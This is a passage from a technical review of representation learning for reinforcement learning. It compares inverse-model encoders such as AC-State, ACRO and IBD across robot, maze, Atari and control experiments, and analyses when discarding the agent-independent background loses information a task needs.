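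- **Predict something the background barely affects.** This could be a small number of true action labels, or the motion of pixels between frames. The difference between the codes for one movement in front of two backgrounds, as it appears in the predictions, is then at most 6 times the prediction error plus 3 times the amount by which the target itself varies with the background.

In a small simulated grid with non-linear models, training with either of the last two remedies kept the codes consistent at every noise level, while the standard codes became less consistent as noise increased. The remedies also improved control in a simulated benchmark with distracting backgrounds. However, they rely on paired recordings and action labels, which ordinary videos lack.

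### On a street and in a home

An ordinary street or home violates most of these assumptions in some way. The examples in the table do not come from the papers.

| Assumption | On a street | In a home |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous transitions are almost deterministic | Other cars pull out unpredictably and block the way | Wheels slip on a rug, and a cat sits in the doorway |
| Every episode starts in the same state | Nobody can put the traffic back | Someone must return the robot and the furniture to their places |
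| Every endogenous state can be reached from every other | A crashed car stays crashed | A broken cup stays broken |
| The exogenous state soon forgets its past | Daylight follows a daily cycle | A heating timer repeats every day |
| Recent images reveal the endogenous state | A parked lorry hides a car that is about to turn | A cup has been in a closed cupboard since yesterday |
| Recorded behaviour ignores exogenous variables | Drivers stop at red lights | People get up when the telephone rings |

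No single result covers every row. PPE and CRAFT need the first two assumptions. STEEL drops the common starting state but needs the first, third and fourth. Wu and colleagues assume only that a window of images reveals the endogenous state, but the window must have a fixed length, so it can't show where a cup was put away before the window began. MusIK allows random transitions but gives no useful guarantee when the background persists over time.

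Even where an assumption holds, the number of endogenous states is a further obstacle, because PPE's bound grows with the square of that number. Ten nearby cars that can block the agent's way, with 20 possible positions each, have about 10¹³ arrangements, all of which count as endogenous. A home with 20 movable objects and ten possible places for each has 10²⁰. The theorems' bounds do not grow with details irrelevant to the agent's movements, but many details in traffic and homes are relevant.

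The assumptions are most realistic for something like a robot arm at a fixed table. The arm moves almost exactly as commanded, can return to any position and is always in view of the camera, while people and screens behind it are the exogenous noise. Even there, the assumptions require that the table hold few movable objects and that nobody reach into the arm's path.

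## What trained encoders kept and dropped in experiments

An encoder can fail by keeping part of the background or by losing part of the endogenous state, and a single score may not show which. Lamb and colleagues measured both errors when they tested AC-State on a real robot arm, in simulated mazes and in a simulated house. Later experiments used recorded behaviour and continuous movement.

### A robot arm with nine positions

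The arm moved between the cells of an imaginary three-by-three grid, with imaginary walls between some of them. It could move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it was. Lamb and colleagues gave it random commands for six hours without a reset, and a camera took a picture after each one, which produced 14,000 samples. The camera's view also included a large television playing a looped video at double speed, four drinking-bird toys, a lamp that changed colour, some flashing lights, and people moving about in the background. During the last half hour, the researchers moved or removed some of these objects.

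The researchers trained the encoder on the images and commands, and used the arm's true position only afterwards, to check the codes. They trained a classifier to read the position from the code, compared the learned transitions with the true ones, and trained a decoder to rebuild the image from the code. A large error in the rebuilt image is good here because it means the code contains little of the background.

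| Training task | Position read correctly (%) | Error in transitions (%) | Error in rebuilt image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 33.1 | 66.1 | 45.2 |
| Reconstruct the image | 20.8 | 82.2 | 50.6 |
| Predict the next image | 21.3 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8 | 16.6 | 88.7 |
| AC-State | 99.8 | 0.5 | 88.0 |

The two inverse models dropped the background about equally well, and the television and lamp were blank in the pictures rebuilt from AC-State's codes. The one-step model kept less information about the arm, because it merged the three cells in the middle row (centre-left, centre and centre-right). A one-step model can merge them without predicting commands any worse only if walls stop the arm from moving directly between them, since such a move would otherwise look like the command to stay. A move up or down from the middle row ends in a cell with its own code,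 which is enough to identify the command.

The one-step model's 87 per cent accuracy suggests that it did not always give the three cells the same code. If it had, and the arm had visited all nine cells equally often, no classifier could have been right more than seven times in nine, or 78 per cent.

The encoder trained on reconstruction instead erred by merging cells in which the arm looked similar, whether or not the same commands led to them.

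### Nine mazes and a house

In the maze experiments, each image showed nine mazes side by side with an agent in each. The recorded actions moved only one agent, and the others moved at random. With 68 positions in each maze, the nine agents have about 3 × 10¹⁶ possible arrangements. AC-State learned to recover the controlled agent's position almost perfectly and ignore the other eight from 3,000 samples of random movement, or about 44 for each position in the controlled agent's maze. Levine and colleagues later used the same layout to compare AC-State with ACDF.

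Lamb and colleagues tested exploration in their maze with added reset actions that send the agent back to the start. They say a third of all actions are resets, but their appendix lists four resets and four ordinary moves, which would be half. Random actions reached at most 25 per cent of the positions in 25,000 samples. The table shows how far the agent got when it instead planned routes to rarely visited codes.

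| Training task | Positions reached (of 68) | Error in transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 20 | 92.2 |
| Reconstruct the image | 20 | 91.7 |
| Predict the next image | 25 | 97.1 |
| AC-State | 68 | 0.0 |

The encoder and the exploration depend on each other in this test, because an encoder that records the other agents assigns a new code to a familiar position whenever they move. AC-State reached 27 positions after 2,000 samples, 63 after 8,000 and all 68 after 18,000. By then it used 79 codes, eleven of them duplicates.

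The house experiment used Matterport, a simulator with photographs from real houses. The agent walked at random from one viewpoint to another for 20,000 steps. At each viewpoint the encoder received twelve pictures covering all directions. At some steps the researchers tilted the camera at random to one of three heights, which served as the exogenous noise. They trained one classifier to predict the viewpoint from the code and another to predict the camera's height. Of the methods compared, AC-State kept the most information about the viewpoint and the least about the height, and it produced the fewest surplus codes. The encoders trained by reconstruction, by predicting the next image and by a contrastive task kept information about both the viewpoint and the height.

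This is weaker evidence than the robot arm provides. The "action" the model had to predict was the name of the next viewpoint, so the labels identified the places the code was supposed to discover. The test still shows that the method can drop a camera movement that changes the whole picture.

### Recorded movements in front of busy backgrounds

AC-State's finite list of codes suits nine positions, but not a walking body whose joints can take any angle. Islam and colleagues adapted the method to such bodies and called their version ACRO (Agent-Centric Representations for Offline RL). "Offline" means that the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions of its own. Like AC-State, ACRO predicts the first action taken between two images, which can be up to 15 steps apart. But its code is 256 numbers that can take any value, and it has no bottleneck.

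The exogenous terms cancel whether or not the number of states is finite, so the background still doesn't help ACRO predict actions. Without a bottleneck, though, nothing forces the network to discard the background. Training only encourages it to emphasize whatever reveals the actions.

Some leftover background also does less harm in ACRO than in AC-State. AC-State builds a table with one row per code, so every duplicate adds a row to fill in. ACRO feeds its code into a second neural network, which tends to treat similar codes similarly. Leftover background can still do harm, since Islam and colleagues prove that extra background information can break Bellman completeness, a condition that many offline methods need for their guarantees.

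The researchers tested ACRO on recordings of a simulated running cheetah, a two-legged walker, and a humanoid. The agents that made the recordings ranged from half-trained to expert. The researchers trained each encoder for 100,000 steps, froze it, and used its codes to train a policy with TD3+BC, an offline method that optimizes for high reward but penalizes actions unlike the recorded ones. The highest possible return is 1,000.

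Three of the five competitors were contrastive methods. DRIML and Homer link earlier and later images, while CURL links two altered copies of one image. The other two were DrQ-v2, which trains its encoder from rewards alone using randomly shifted images, and a one-step inverse model. The images had no distractors, and the table averages the returns over the four recordings for each body.

| Method | Cheetah | Walker | Humanoid | All |
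|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRO | 466 | 651 | 131 | 416 |
| DrQ-v2 | 379 | 632 | 81 | 364 |
| Homer | 367 | 562 | 52 | 327 |
| CURL | 299 | 547 | 53 | 300 |
| One-step inverse | 303 | 505 | 57 | 288 |
| DRIML | 368 | 399 | 43 | 270 |

ACRO had the best return on 11 of the 12 recordings. With a blank background there is no exogenous noise to filter, so its lead here must have another cause. An encoder that predicts actions over several steps may represent the body's pose more usefully.

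Islam and colleagues then added distractors at two levels of difficulty. At the medium level, they put a still picture in a corner of the image or beside it, with a new picture for each episode, or played one fixed video in the background. At the hard level, the background was a still picture or a video that changed with every episode, or the image showed nine bodies of the same kind in a grid. The recorded actions controlled one body, and the others moved at random.

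ACRO outscored all five competitors in these settings, averaged over the bodies. At the medium level, its scores hardly varied with the type of distractor, while the competitors' scores varied a lot. All the methods scored lower at the hard level, especially when each episode had a new video.

For the fixed-video distractor, the researchers made new recordings with an agent that saw the video in its own images while it acted. The video may therefore have influenced the recorded behaviour, which would violate an assumption of the theory, but ACRO still did best.

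The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the codes. Images rebuilt from ACRO's codes showed the cheetah's pose but little of the background. Those from DRIML's codes kept more of the background, and those from DrQ's lost the cheetah. The researchers also compared the codes of images that differed only in the background or only in the pose, and computed a similarity score that is higher when the background has less influence. With a new video in each episode, ACRO scored 0.80, DrQ 0.35 and DRIML 0.03. With a single fixed video, DrQ scored 0.53 and ACRO 0.45. ACRO therefore reduces the influence of the background without removing it, as expected of a method with no bottleneck.

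### Does looking several steps ahead help?

Islam and colleagues also removed or added parts of ACRO one at a time and measured the return on three recordings, one from a random policy, one from the replay memory of a half-trained agent and one from an expert.

| Variant | Random | Replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRO | 82.9 | 228.8 | 525.8 |
| One step ahead only | 94.7 | 241.0 | 187.5 |
| No later image (behaviour cloning) | 0.5 | 229.4 | 496.8 |
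| Number of steps k as an extra input | 43.1 | 251.8 | 302.2 |

ACRO is the only variant that does well on every kind of recording, but on each kind a simpler variant does about as well. On the random and replay recordings, a one-step model was enough. On the expert recording, the one-step model did badly, but behaviour cloning came within 29 points of ACRO, and the returns of both varied by 90 to 100 points between runs. The advantage of the multistep model is that researchers don't need to know in advance which kind of recording they have. Islam and colleagues suspect that longer horizons help only if the recorded policy is good enough for an action's effects to last.

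A separate experiment varied the quality of the recordings by replacing between 10 and 50 per cent of an expert's actions with random ones. All the methods did worse as the share of random actions rose, but those that predict actions declined less than the contrastive method DRIML. In theory random actions are ideal for training the encoder, but they leave the policy, which learns from the same recordings, fewer good examples to copy.

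The researchers tested discrete actions on four Atari games. They placed an unrelated photograph beside the game screen and changed it every episode. As before, they trained the encoder first and then froze it, but they learned the policy with a decision transformer, which predicts the next action from past states and actions and the return still to be earned.

| Game | One-step inverse | DRIML | AC-State | ACRO |
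|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3.8 | 1.0 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Pong | 8.6 | −20.0 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| Qbert | 536 | 278 | 388 | 657 |
| Seaquest | 274 | 94 | 985 | 972 |

In Breakout and Seaquest, the two multistep methods, ACRO and AC-State, scored several times as high as the one-step model. Their scores were close to each other in three of the games. In Qbert, ACRO had a large lead, but scores varied widely across the five runs. The bottleneck therefore seems to matter little when a neural network, rather than a table, uses the codes.

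### Distractors that share a cause with the actions

In the experiments described so far, the distractors had no link to the agent's actions, except perhaps where the agent that recorded the data could see the video. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) describes tests in which the distractors resemble the true state or share a cause with the actions. The observations are lists of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, so the problem is to select the right numbers rather than build a code from pixels. The researchers used six simulated control tasks with 5 to 24 true variables each, and added 6, 50 or 100 distractors that evolve by themselves. Some distractors vary on the same scale and at the same pace as the true variables, and others drift upwards during an episode, as rewards often do.

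The proposed method, Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), tests each variable separately:

1. It records 80 runs of 200 steps under a simple probing policy, which moves the joints in waves and reacts weakly to the state.
2. It records 80 more runs with purely random actions.
3. For each variable, it measures the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps in every run, and tests whether the two sets of runs differ.
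4. It keeps the variables that differ, with a correction for the large number of tests.

A policy trained on the variables IBD selected performed as well as one trained on exactly the true variables in 11 of 12 settings. IBD also kept variables that the agent only partly controls, even when the agent caused only about 5 per cent of their variation.

One method compared with IBD was a multistep inverse model that predicts the action from observations three steps apart. To rank the variables, the researchers set each one to zero in turn and measured how much the prediction got worse. They then kept as many of the top-ranked variables as there were true ones, a number they did not give to IBD.

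On *reacher*, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, the inverse model selected six variables when there were 50 distractors. Two of the six were distractors, so it missed two of the six true variables. The resulting policy had a return of 28, compared with 929 for IBD and 12 for a policy that received every variable. The missing variables are the more likely cause of the low return, although the researchers attribute it to the two distractors. With 100 distractors, IBD kept all six true variables and about one distractor on average, and its return was still 907.

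The inverse model did better on some other tasks, and its policies beat those trained on every variable in three of the four settings where it was tested. It learned only from the probing policy's data. Because that policy moves the joints in regular waves, distractors that depend on time may have helped the model predict the actions.

A further experiment tested this kind of link directly, using a hidden process that changed slowly and at random. The process could influence the agent's actions, drive 12 extra distractors, or do both. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three tasks. A score is 1 if a method selects exactly the true variables, and lower if it includes wrong ones or misses true ones.

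| Method | No link | Process pushes actions only | Process drives distractors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Multistep inverse model | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Strongest statistical link to the actions | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

When the process did both, the inverse model kept 3.4 of the 12 linked distractors on average. It kept 8.4 in the walker task and none in the reacher task.

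This failure has the same cause as the one in the example of the robot that obeyed the crossing light: the policy was not endogenous. Training the inverse model on IBD's random runs, which meet the theory's condition, would have tested the multistep objective more fairly.

### A world model that ignores a stray dot

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) combines a one-step inverse model with a model that predicts the next code. The researchers tested it on images of coloured dots and counted the directions in which the codes varied. When the agent moved one dot and another moved at random, the dots' positions had four coordinates, but the codes varied in only two directions, those of the agent's dot. In another test, the agent moved two dots separately and a pair of dots together, while a fifth dot moved at random. The actions and the codes both had six dimensions.

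The random dot did not help predict the action. Encoding it also made the next code harder to predict, so the forward model pushed the encoder to leave it out. This push would be weaker for a distractor that moved on a regular path, which would be easier to predict. The dot experiments did not include such a distractor.

Another test changed what the agent could do but kept the images the same. A triangle shifted and turned in every version, but the recorded actions covered both movements, only the shifts, or neither. The researchers then trained a decoder on the frozen codes.

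- With control of position and rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle that pointed the right way.
- With control of position only, it drew a round blur in the right place, because the code had lost the orientation.
- With no control, all images had the same code and the decoder drew an average of all positions.

The orientation is equally visible in both versions. The encoder dropped it in the second only because the rotation no longer depended on the recorded actions.

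For planning, the agent received a picture of the goal and searched for actions that would bring its predicted code close to the goal's code. A comparison method replaced the inverse model with a penalty that spreads the codes evenly. The two methods did about equally well on three two-dimensional tasks. On the fourth task, in which a gripper has to move a cube, the agent succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts with the inverse model and 59 per cent with the spreading penalty. These four tasks had no added distractors, so the gain does not come from filtering noise.

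Objects that the agent moves indirectly were harder to keep. In a task where a dot pushes a T-shaped block, a small network could recover the block's orientation from the codes with an R² of 0.88 (1 is perfect recovery), compared with 0.99 from codes trained with the spreading penalty. A one-step inverse model can identify the action from the dot's own movement, so it requires little information about the block.

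The weight of the inverse loss also needed tuning for each task, with values ranging from 0.1 to 30. The best value for navigating between two rooms caused almost complete failure with a two-jointed arm.

The researchers acknowledge that their encoder may discard information that a later task needs. They "consider this a feature rather than a bug".

### Keeping an unstable body upright

Toso and colleagues also tried action reconstruction, which predicts all the actions between two codes, on image-based control tasks. Their encoder received two successive images, the difference between them, and direct measurements of the agent's body. They compared this encoder with ones trained to predict the next code under the same spreading penalty.

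In the pole-balancing task, a standard linear controller derived from the learned model kept the pole up in all ten trials when training included action reconstruction, and in none when it did not. Two planning methods that search through many possible futures and frequently replan succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with either encoder. The codes learned without action reconstruction therefore kept some information about the pole, but they were too inaccurate near the balance point for a controller that relies on a local approximation.

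The difference was larger for a simulated two-legged walker controlled by a planner of this searching kind. Over 500 steps the walker covered 9.2 metres with action reconstruction, less than 0.7 metres without it, and 14.4 metres when the planner used the true simulator. The two kinds of training did about equally well in a maze with a point-like robot, which cannot fall over, so the advantage appeared where the body was unstable. The tests contained no distractors, so they show what the encoder keeps but not what it drops.

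### What the tasks rewarded

An encoder that drops everything the agent cannot affect will fail if the reward depends on such a variable. Almost none of these experiments could reveal that failure:

- **AC-State.** The robot, maze and house experiments had no reward. Lamb and colleagues measured how well the codes matched the endogenous state, so dropping everything else counted as success.
- **ACRO.** Islam and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the endogenous state and the action. In their control tasks it depended on how the agent's own body moved, and in the Atari games the added photographs had no effect on the score.
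- **Sensorimotor world models.** There was no reward, and success meant bringing the agent, or an object that it could move, to the position shown in the goal picture.
- **Unstable bodies.** Success in the work by Toso and colleagues depended on the agent's own balance, movement or position.

In *Discovering What You Can Control*, the added distractors never changed the reward. Even those that rise like a typical reward depend only on the time since the episode began. The reacher task comes closest to an exception, because its reward depends on a target that the arm cannot move and whose position changes between episodes.

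The observations avoid this problem because they give the target's position relative to the tip of the arm. That position changes whenever the arm moves, so a method that keeps whatever the actions change will keep it. If the observations had given the target's fixed coordinates in the room, random actions would not have changed them, and IBD would have removed the location the arm had to find.

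## Whether the endogenous state is enough for the task

Whether an agent can do its task with the endogenous state alone depends on the reward.

### Two kinds of sufficiency

A representation is sufficient for a task if an agent that receives only the codes can do as well as one that receives the whole images. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of sufficiency. A representation is π*-sufficient if any two states with the same code have the same optimal action. It is Q*-sufficient if any two such states also have the same value for every action, meaning the average return from taking that action and then acting optimally. Both kinds depend on the reward, so a representation can be sufficient for one task and not for another.

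If the corridor robot earns a reward of 1 for every step that it begins in cell 5, moving right is the best action in every cell. An encoder that maps all images to a single code is therefore π*-sufficient, but it is not Q*-sufficient because the robot can expect a higher return from cell 4 than from cell 0.

Rakelly and colleagues cite an earlier proof that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the values of actions by trial and error, finds an optimal policy if the code is Q*-sufficient. If the code is only π*-sufficient, the optimal policy can be written as a function of the code, but the agent may never learn it.

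### The argument for the endogenous state

The argument that the endogenous state is sufficient has three premises:

1. Each image determines the endogenous state.
2. The next endogenous state depends only on the current one and the action, and the exogenous state evolves by itself.
3. The reward depends only on the endogenous state and the action.

Efroni and colleagues prove the conclusion by working backwards from the last step of an episode. At the last step, the value of an action is just its reward, which by the third premise depends only on s and a. At the step before, the value is the current reward plus the average of the best value available afterwards:

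Q(x, a) = R(s, a) + Σ_{s′,ξ′} T(s′ | s, a) × T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ) × max_b Q(s′, b)

The best value afterwards depends on s′ but not on ξ′. The probabilities T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ) therefore add up to 1 and drop out:

Q(x, a) = R(s, a) + Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) × max_b Q(s′, b)

The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the optimal values never depend on the exogenous state. The endogenous state is therefore Q*-sufficient, and at least one optimal policy depends only on that state. Efroni, Foster and colleagues similarly prove that the value of every endogenous policy, not just the best one, depends only on the endogenous variables, again provided that the reward does.

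The first two premises are part of the definition of an Ex-BMDP, but the third is an additional assumption. If the reward depends on ξ, the proof fails at its first step, because the value of the last action varies with ξ. An inverse model's training data contain no rewards, so they cannot show whether the third premise holds.

Islam and colleagues, who assume the third premise, also checked whether ACRO drops information that a task needs. They trained it on 500,000 samples from each of two grid worlds with a movable block. In one the agent pushed the block, and in the other it pulled the block until it reached the edge of the grid. The codes recorded the positions of both agent and block and left out the noise. This is good evidence that ACRO keeps objects the agent can move, but the test included nothing relevant to a task that the agent could not control.

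### Subtracting a reward that the agent cannot affect

The third premise is stricter than it needs to be. Dietterich and colleagues divide the reward into two parts:

R = R_exo(ξ) + R_end(s, ξ, a)

They prove that the optimal value divides in the same way, into V_exo(ξ) and V_end(s, ξ). The agent's actions change neither the current exogenous reward nor the future of ξ, so the expected total exogenous reward is the same whatever the agent does. Any policy that is optimal for R_end alone is therefore optimal for the full reward.

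Suppose the corridor robot receives a bonus of 1 at every step when the light is green, whatever it does. If the light is green half the time, the bonus adds an average of 10 to every policy's return over 20 steps, so removing it doesn't change which policy is best.

Subtracting such a reward can save a lot of data. Dietterich and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of trial runs needed to estimate a policy's value, and this bound is proportional to the variance of the return. Suppose the bonus is 10 instead of 1, and the light takes a new random colour at each of the 20 steps. The bonuses then contribute 20 × 25 = 500 to the variance. If the rest of the return has a variance of 5 and is unrelated to the light, subtracting the bonuses makes the bound 101 times smaller. Subtraction increases the variance only if the two parts of the return have a strong enough negative correlation.

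However, R_end may still depend on ξ. To drop ξ altogether in an Ex-BMDP, we need a reward of the form f(ξ) + g(s, a). A reward has this form exactly when the difference in reward between any two pairs of endogenous state and action is the same for every exogenous state.

The green-light bonus passes this test. But until we subtract the bonus, the endogenous state is only π*-sufficient: it is enough to choose optimal actions but not to predict their values, because every action is worth more when the light is green.

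### The crossing light

Suppose the robot is in cell 5 and must decide once whether to cross. The light is red or green, each with probability 1/2. The reward is 1 for crossing on green, -10 for crossing on red, and 0 for waiting.

| Action | Light is green | Light is red | Average over both colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot's code leaves out the light, it has to make the same choice for both colours. Crossing earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5 on average, so the best choice is to wait and earn 0. If the code includes the light, the robot can cross on green and wait on red, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average.

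This reward fails the test for subtraction. Crossing earns 1 more than waiting when the light is green and 10 less when it is red, so subtracting a bonus that depends only on the colour cannot remove the reward's dependence on it. The light is still exogenous, so an encoder that gives the red and green images the same code has found the correct endogenous state.

More training does not help a robot with this code, because waiting is the best it can do. If it has ten chances to cross, with a new random colour each time, it still earns 0. A robot whose code includes the light almost always finds a green light and earns 0.999 on average.

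A robot without the light in its code may also cross when it should wait. If the light is green 95 per cent of the time, crossing regardless of colour earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, which is better than waiting. The robot's best policy is then to cross every time, so it crosses on red one time in twenty. Its average return is positive, so anyone who looks only at that average may not notice the problem. A robot with the light in its code would average 0.95 and never cross on red.

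### A paddle and a falling fruit

Rakelly and colleagues studied the same weakness in general terms and in a video game. Training an inverse model maximizes what they call inverse information, the amount by which the code of a later image improves the prediction of an action from the current code. They call a training objective sufficient only if every representation that maximizes it is sufficient. An encoder that keeps the whole image also maximizes inverse information, so an objective that fails this standard can still produce a good encoder by chance.

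"Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?" proves that inverse information is not sufficient for all reward functions, even if the code must also predict the current reward. The proof uses a small world in which two states share a code, although the agent must take different actions in them to reach a reward. Every pair of successive codes still identifies the action, and the current reward is the same in both states, so neither requirement forces the code to distinguish them. Planning with the merged code earned half the best possible return.

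The experiment used a game called *catcher*, in which the agent moves a paddle left or right along the bottom of the screen to catch a piece of fruit that falls from the top. The agent gets a positive reward for a catch and a negative one for a miss. The paddle and the fruit don't affect each other's motion, but the reward depends on both positions.

They collected 50,000 steps of random play, trained the inverse model's encoder on them, froze it, and then trained an agent on its codes. They set the strength of the encoder's bottleneck so that it didn't worsen action prediction. The agent learned more slowly and reached a lower final return than one whose encoder had been trained to predict the next code from the current code and action. A decoder trained to recover the fruit's position from the inverse model's codes had a high error, which confirms that the encoder had largely discarded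 that information.

Reward prediction would not reliably make the code keep the fruit's column either. While the fruit is in the air, the reward is zero whatever the column, so the code can predict the current reward without recording the column. The reward depends on whether the paddle is in the right place only when it is too late to move.

Rakelly and colleagues varied the experiment to rule out other explanations:

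- **Different training for the agent.** They trained the agent's value estimates directly on near-optimal values, instead of letting it learn them by trial and error. The agent with the inverse model's codes still played badly, so the learning method was not to blame.
- **Distracting backgrounds.** They drew ten coloured circles behind the game, first at new random positions in every frame and then bouncing around the screen. The inverse model still produced codes that were poor for the task. With the random circles, its disadvantage was larger than on a plain background.
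- **Expert data.** They trained the encoder on the play of an optimal agent instead of a random one, and the agent that used its codes again did poorly.

A self-driving car waiting at a traffic light does not control the light, so a representation learned by predicting actions may omit the light's colour, and the resulting policy may run the light.

### What a longer horizon repairs

The definition of inverse information allows any number of steps between the two images, but the *catcher* encoder was a one-step inverse model, trained only on adjacent images. A one-step model can also lose information about things the agent does control, and a multistep model corrects this.

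Suppose the robot in the corridor receives a reward of 1 for every step that it begins in cell 3. It should press right in cell 2 and left in cell 5, but the one-step encoder with three codes gives these two cells the same code. If we also require the code to predict the current reward, cells 0 and 3 need different codes, because only cell 3 gives a reward. Cells 2 and 5 both give no reward, so they can still share a code, as can cells 1 and 4, and every pair of successive codes still identifies the button. A policy that presses right on the code shared by cells 2 and 5 reaches the reward from cell 2 but pushes against the wall forever in cell 5. A multistep model with a horizon of three steps avoids this failure because it needs a separate code for every cell.

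A longer horizon does not make the representation encode the fruit or the light. Under random play, the exogenous terms cancel for any number of steps between the images, so the fruit's position never helps to predict the paddle's movements. More data or a larger network does not change that. A better bottleneck makes the representation worse for the task because it removes the fruit more thoroughly.

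The cancellation depends on an endogenous policy, but an expert at *catcher* reacts to the fruit, so its policy is not endogenous. This made no difference with adjacent images, probably because the paddle's two positions are usually enough to show which way it moved. With images further apart, the fruit could help predict the first move whenever the paddle's positions leave it in doubt. But they seldom do if the expert goes straight to the fruit and stays there, so multistep training on expert play may drop the fruit too.

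An encoder without a bottleneck, such as ACRO's, may keep some information about the fruit, which the agent might then learn to use. But the training objective does not ensure that the encoder keeps enough.

### Keeping half of the background

One reply to these examples is that filtering makes values easier to learn. Islam and colleagues support this with two results about Bellman completeness. A code meets this condition if, whenever a value estimate depends only on the code and the action, the values calculated from it one step earlier do too.

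They prove that the endogenous state meets this condition and give an example in which extra background information breaks it. The agent has only one action, the reward is always zero, and the observation is two bits. The second bit never changes. The first bit flips at every step if the second is 1, and otherwise stays the same. The agent affects nothing, so the endogenous state has only one value.

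Suppose an encoder keeps the first bit and drops the second, and the value estimate equals the first bit. The table shows the values one step earlier.

| First bit | Second bit | First bit at the next step | Value one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the first bit is 1, the earlier value can be 1 or 0, depending on the bit that the encoder dropped. No function of the first bit alone can be correct in both cases, so the code is incomplete.

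The condition fails when an encoder keeps only one of the two bits, and holds when it keeps both or neither. The result is therefore a reason not to keep only part of a background process, but it isn't a reason to leave out the crossing light. A code with the cell and the light's colour is complete if the light takes a new random colour at each step, but if the light runs on a timer, the code also needs the timer.

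The proof that the endogenous state is complete also assumes that the reward depends only on that state and the action. The crossing rewards violate this assumption. If the value estimate starts at zero everywhere, the value of crossing one step earlier is the reward, which is 1 or −10 depending on the light's colour, and no function of the cell and the action can give both. Islam and colleagues warn that a code that is too coarse may merge states with different optimal values. The endogenous state is such a code when the reward depends jointly on the light and the action.

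### Exploring with one representation and acting on another

A stronger reply is that the agent can explore with the endogenous state without having to base its final decisions on it. Efroni and colleagues do this in Predictive Path Elimination, whose short list of action sequences covers the exogenous states as well as the endogenous ones. If the reward depends only on the endogenous state, the agent then plans with the transitions it has learned. If the reward may also depend on the exogenous state, they use Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), whose policies take the whole image as input.

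PSDP chooses a policy for the last step first and works backwards. At each step, the agent follows a random sequence from the list to reach that step, takes a random action, and then follows the policies already chosen for the later steps. It records the image, the action and the rewards that follow. PSDP then uses these records to pick the candidate policy with the highest estimated reward.

Suppose the robot has reached cell 5 in 400 runs and then crossed or waited at random, with 100 runs for each combination of colour and action. To evaluate the policy "cross on green, wait on red", we take the 200 runs in which the robot acted that way. Their total reward is 100, or 0.5 per run. To evaluate always crossing, we take the 200 runs in which it crossed. Their total reward is 100 − 1,000 = −900, or −4.5 per run. PSDP therefore learns to obey the light, although the robot ignored it on the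 way to cell 5.

Efroni and colleagues prove that the number of episodes PSDP needs is of the order of

S² × A × H⁴ × ln(|Π| × H / δ) / ε²

where Π is the set of candidate policies, ε the acceptable loss in value when transitions are deterministic, and δ the risk of failure. The number of exogenous states does not appear. Planning with an endogenous reward takes only about S × A × H² / ε² episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. For the six cells of the corridor and 20 steps, that is 2,400 times fewer, leaving aside constants and logarithms, so allowing the reward to depend on the background is expensive.

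The guarantee also assumes that, whatever policies the agent follows later, the set of candidate policies Π contains one that picks the best action for every image. Π must therefore include policies that respond to the light, and the algorithm has to find the best candidate, which may be hard with real images. The two experiments with Predictive Path Elimination did not test this route, because both planned with the learned transitions.

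PSDP can respond to the light because its policies still receive the images. Many methods don't give their policies the images. AC-State plans with its codes, ACRO's policy learns from frozen codes, and the policy in *Discovering What You Can Control* learns only from the selected variables. None of these methods can use a crossing light that the filter has removed, however large the reward.

An example from Bastankhah and colleagues shows that a useful code may be unsuitable for choosing actions even when the reward is endogenous. They consider two versions of a game, with the buttons for jumping and crouching swapped between them. Their forward representation, which groups states by what the agent can bring about next, gives matching states in the two versions the same code. This makes sense for learning skills, since the agent can do the same things in both. But a policy that received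 only this code could not tell which button to press to jump. The problem does not arise in their theory because the policy receives the full state.

To check whether the endogenous state is enough, one can train one policy on the filtered observations and another on the full ones. If the second gets a clearly higher return, the filter may have removed something the task needs. A small difference is weak evidence, because returns vary between runs. In one setting in *Discovering What You Can Control*, a walker trained on all the variables got a return of 902, while one trained on exactly the variables it could control got 785 (standard deviation 128 over five runs), although none of the extra variables affected the reward. The check can also miss a real loss, because a policy trained on full images may do badly for another reason, such as a background that makes learning hard.

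## Other agents and people among the discarded variables

People in an agent's environment can be part of the background, obstacles, potential victims or the reason for the task. Researchers who train encoders to predict actions argue that these encoders don't drop too much, because whatever interacts with the agent stays in the representation. Lamb and colleagues use "exogenous" only for things that "can never interact with the agent". Islam and colleagues begin with a robot in a busy street and call the people who cross its route "extremely relevant", unlike the birds in the sky. Their summary lists people walking in the background among the things the robot should ignore.

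The table applies this answer to five people in the corridor. The last column lists what recordings of random actions must contain before encoding information about that person can reduce the training loss.

| What the person does | In an Ex-BMDP | In the 2018 definition | What the recordings must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks past behind a glass wall | exogenous | exogenous | Nothing would be enough |
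| Blocks the robot without noticing it | endogenous | exogenous | Moments when the robot runs into them |
| Stumbles when the robot bumps into them | endogenous | endogenous | Contact that leaves a visible trace within the prediction horizon |
| Steps aside when the robot comes near | endogenous | endogenous | Approaches, and a visible reaction within the horizon |
| Signals what the robot should do | exogenous | exogenous | Nothing would be enough |

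The Ex-BMDP definition correctly counts people who block the robot, or who stumble or step aside because of it, as part of the endogenous state. But the encoder learns from recordings, in which a person the robot could affect but never did looks the same as one it cannot affect.

### The block test

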